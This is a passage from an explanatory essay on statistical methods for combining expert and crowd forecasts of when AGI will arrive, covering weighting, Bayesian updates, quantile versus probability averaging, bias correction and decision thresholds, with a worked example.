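The average weight combines cases where people pick one estimate with cases where they average the two. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick, people picked one estimate in close to half of cases and took the simple average in only about a fifth. Picking one works well if one judge is much better and easy to identify, and its advantage over averaging is then larger if both judges share a bias. Otherwise, averaging is usually safer.

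Two further findings suggest that people who disagree with a large community will give its forecast too little weight. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. *Receiving other people's advice* reports that more knowledgeable people discount advice more, and that everyone gives advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. An AI specialist who disagrees with a panel by 20 years is therefore likely to discount its forecast for both reasons.

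People combine estimates better when none of them is their own. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's, even though the feedback on accuracy was identical. A forecaster can apply this by asking how much weight they would give their own estimate if it came from a stranger with the same track record.

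### Adding only the evidence the community lacks

A weighted average always falls between the two forecasts, which is wrong if the forecaster and the crowd hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way. A forecaster who can name the evidence the crowd lacks can instead start from the crowd's probability and update it by Bayes' rule:

new log-odds = crowd's log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

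The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Suppose the crowd gives AGI a 20% chance by a certain date, or odds of 1:4, and the forecaster has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3:4, or a probability of about 43%.

If the crowd has already taken account of half of this evidence, in log terms, only the other half should count. Half of log 3 is log √3, so the odds are multiplied by √3, or about 1.73, instead of 3. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.43 and the probability to 30%. The size of the update therefore depends as much on the share of the evidence the crowd has already counted as on the strength of the evidence.

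The crowd's movement helps to estimate that share. Suppose the crowd's forecast rises from 15% to 20% after news with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the news caused the whole rise, the crowd has multiplied its odds by about 1.4 when it should have multiplied them by 3, and applying the remaining factor of 2.1 takes the forecast from 20% to 35%. If unrelated evidence caused the rise instead, the crowd has not yet counted the news, and applying the full factor of 3 takes the forecast from 20% to 43%. A forecaster who started at 15% and saw only the news would have an independent impression of 35%. In the second case, the combined forecast is higher than both that impression and the crowd's figure, for the same reason that extremising can improve a crowd's forecast.

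METR's November report on Anthropic could justify this kind of update to LEAP's forecast because it came out after the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, but some panellists may already have accounted for part of it.

This method is easy to abuse, because someone who is only impressed by a model can call that impression a likelihood ratio of 10. Forecasters should estimate the ratio by asking what the evidence would have looked like if AGI were far away. If it would have looked much the same, the ratio is close to 1. Forecasters who can't say what they know that the crowd doesn't are better off using a weighted average.

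### Averaging two date distributions

A forecaster who combines whole distributions also has to choose between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. Averaging probabilities means taking each date and averaging the two forecasts' chances that AGI arrives before it. Averaging quantiles means taking each probability level and averaging the dates at which the two forecasts reach it.

Suppose one forecast of the waiting time has a median of 3 years and the other a median of 20. Both are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, so each gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the forecast's median. The table weights the two forecasts equally. It averages the quantiles in logs because a wait can be many times longer than expected but can't be negative.

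| Forecast | 25% by (years) | 50% by | 75% by | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 | 3 | 5.9 | 34% | 1% |
| Slow | 10.2 | 20 | 39.3 | 1% | 34% |
| Probabilities averaged | 2.8 | 7.7 | 21.3 | 18% | 18% |
| Quantiles averaged in logs | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 9% | 9% |

Both methods give a median of 7.7 years, but averaging probabilities gives twice the chance that AGI arrives within two years and twice the chance that it takes more than 30 years.

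The difference comes from how each method treats disagreement. Averaging probabilities gives a variance equal to the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance between their means, which in logs is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 here. Averaging quantiles leaves out the variance between the means, so the result here is 1. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains that averaging probabilities treats the forecasts as alternative possibilities, whereas averaging quantiles treats them as noisy versions of a single correct forecast.

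Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging forecasters' quantiles always gives a distribution with lower variance than averaging their probabilities. They favoured the quantile average partly because averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces too wide a distribution, and professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation supported this preference. Later evidence is mixed. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found that a standard test would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average is statistically accurate in 28 of 49 studies of expert judgement, compared with the two or three rejections expected by chance. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, found that each method performs better in some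 applications and proposed a compromise between the two, tuned on past data.

AGI forecasters have no such data. Howerton and colleagues recommend that people in this position choose between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities by asking why the forecasts differ. If two members of a team run the same model with slightly different inputs, their forecasts differ mostly because of noise, and averaging their quantiles makes sense. If a forecaster thinks AI will soon automate its own development and a panel mostly doubts it, they hold rival theories. If one theory is right, the truth is probably near one of the two medians, not halfway between them, so averaging probabilities is better. Averaging probabilities also partly compensates if both forecasts are too narrow.

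Another drawback of averaging quantiles for dates is that the result depends on the scale. In the example, averaging plain years instead of logs would give a median of 11.5 years and a 4% chance of AGI within two years. Averaging probabilities gives the same answer on any scale.

A similar choice arises with single probabilities. If two experts say 10% and 1%, averaging their probabilities gives 5.5% and averaging their log-odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when someone has no idea which expert to trust. The difference matters most for unlikely events with large consequences.

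### Correcting for bias without counting it twice

A community forecast that errs in a known direction needs correcting before it is combined with another forecast, because the weighting formula assumes that both are right on average. Economists can estimate the correction from past errors. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that adding a constant term to the combined forecast removes its bias. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits Bates and Granger's original example, in which two sets of monthly forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and combining them reduced the error to 150. Adjusting each month's combined forecast by half of the previous month's error lowers this to 103.

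Any correction to a panel's AGI forecast has to come from results on shorter-term questions, where the correction varies by subject. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated it on climate technology. A reader who suspects that a panel's AGI dates are too late should therefore allow for the possibility that they are not. They might, for example, give a 50% chance that the panel's predicted waiting times are 1.5 times as long as they should be, and a 50% chance that they need no correction.

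A forecaster can easily count the crowd's bias twice, for example by moving the crowd's date earlier to correct for the bias and also giving the crowd less weight because of it. Suppose the crowd's typical error of 1 consists of a constant bias of 0.6 and random error of 0.8 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). If the forecaster's errors are unbiased, unrelated to the crowd's, and typically 1.5 in size, the best weight on the forecaster is 31% before the bias is removed. Removing the bias reduces the crowd's typical error to 0.8, so the forecaster's weight should fall to 22%.

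A forecaster can also double count by correcting the crowd for a bias and then treating the surprises that revealed the bias as private evidence. Suppose the likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier example consists of a factor of 1.5 for AI's unexpectedly high benchmark scores and a factor of 2 for a new report. Correcting the crowd's 20% for the scores multiplies its odds by 1.5. The forecaster should then apply only the factor of 2, which gives 43%. Applying the full factor of 3 would count the scores twice and give 53%.

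Weighted averages are less prone to double counting. If the forecaster's impression and the crowd's forecast each account for the benchmark scores once, their average also counts them once, because the weights add up to 100%. Shifting the average again for those scores would be a mistake. Correcting a crowd that has already learned from its errors would also be a mistake, and many of those who forecast after o3's release had already learned from theirs.

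### From two forecasts to one distribution

This worked example combines LEAP's spring forecast with the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The four steps are to put both forecasts on the same question, correct the panel's forecast, choose a weight and average the probabilities.

LEAP's question is worded more precisely, so both forecasts should use it. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and multiplying this by the conditional quartiles gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A smooth curve through these points implies about 11% by 2035 and 2% by 2030. The 2% figure is probably lower than the average of the individual experts' probabilities, because LEAP's medians leave out most of their disagreement.

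Suppose a forecaster finds the AI Futures Project's case persuasive and starts from its 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. To answer LEAP's question, the forecaster has to allow for a deliberate slowdown and for the time it takes to sell the system at a competitive price and to convince half of LEAP's panel. This imaginary forecaster then gives a 50% chance by 2030 and 70% by 2035, and writes down the independent impression in the table.

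The panel's forecast needs correcting because the panel answered before the autumn's news and because general panels have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. These reasons overlap, so a single correction covers both, with a 50% chance that the panel's published waiting times are right and a 50% chance that they should be a third shorter. The 80% chance of AGI this century stays the same, since recent progress is weak evidence about whether current methods will ever produce AGI.

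Suppose the forecaster's typical error is 1.5 times the corrected panel's and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The formula then gives the forecaster's view a weight of 20%. Bates and Granger designed it for single numbers, so using it to average probabilities is only a rule of thumb. A 20% weight amounts to saying that the forecaster's view has a one-in-five chance of being the right one.

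| AGI by the end of | Panel, as published | Panel, corrected | Forecaster's impression | Combined (20% forecaster, 80% corrected panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 13% |
| 2035 | 11% | 16% | 70% | 27% |
| 2039 | 20% | 27% | 78% | 37% |
| 2050 | 40% | 49% | 85% | 56% |
| 2065 | 60% | 66% | 90% | 71% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% | 95% | 83% |

The combined median is 2046, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 2035 to the early 2070s. The panel's median, not conditioned on AGI arriving this century, was about 2057. Correcting the panel's forecast moved the median to 2051, and adding the forecaster's moved it another five years earlier.

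The forecaster's estimate affects the combined chance of AGI in the near term far more than it affects the combined median. Of the 13% chance of AGI by 2030, ten percentage points come from the forecaster and three from the panel. Changing the forecaster's weight to 10% or 30% would move the median only to 2049 or 2044, but would change the chance of AGI by 2030 to 9% or 18%. Two people arguing over whether the combined median should be 2044 or 2049 may therefore be overlooking a twofold disagreement about the chance of AGI in the next four years.

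### When to act on the spread

The median is the best single date for someone who loses equally from each year of being too early and each year of being too late. A modeller who needs one central scenario might be in that position, but few people preparing for AGI are. Suppose someone has to choose a date by which to be ready. Each year that AGI arrives before they are ready costs a, and each year that they are ready before AGI arrives costs b. Their expected cost is lowest if they choose the date by which the chance of AGI is

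b / (a + b).

If being unprepared is as bad as being ready too soon, the date to be ready by is the median of the combined forecast, 2046. If being unprepared is nine times as bad, it is the date by which the forecast reaches a 10% probability, which falls before the end of 2030.

Many decisions depend on a single probability rather than a date. Howerton and colleagues give the example of a health official who needs the chance that a hospital will run out of beds. A government might consider a $1 billion programme that would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2030 and be useless otherwise. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 10%. The published panel forecast of 2% is below that threshold, and the combined forecast of 13% is above it. With a weight of 10% on the forecaster, the combined forecast would be just below 10%, so the government should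 focus on that weight and on the quality of the forecaster's evidence, since refining the median would not help.

The chance that AGI arrives late matters too. A 30-year-old who stopped paying into a pension because of an independent impression that AGI will arrive in 2030 would be ignoring the combined forecast, which gives a 73% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2035 and a 17% chance that it will not arrive this century.

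When a distribution mixes two rival theories, a plan built around the median may suit neither. In the earlier example with medians of 3 and 20 years, the combined median was 7.7 years, but the chance of AGI arriving within two years of that date is only 13%. It is often better to take cheap precautions against the early case now, keep long-term commitments that would be worthwhile in the late case, and decide in advance which observations would justify spending more on either.
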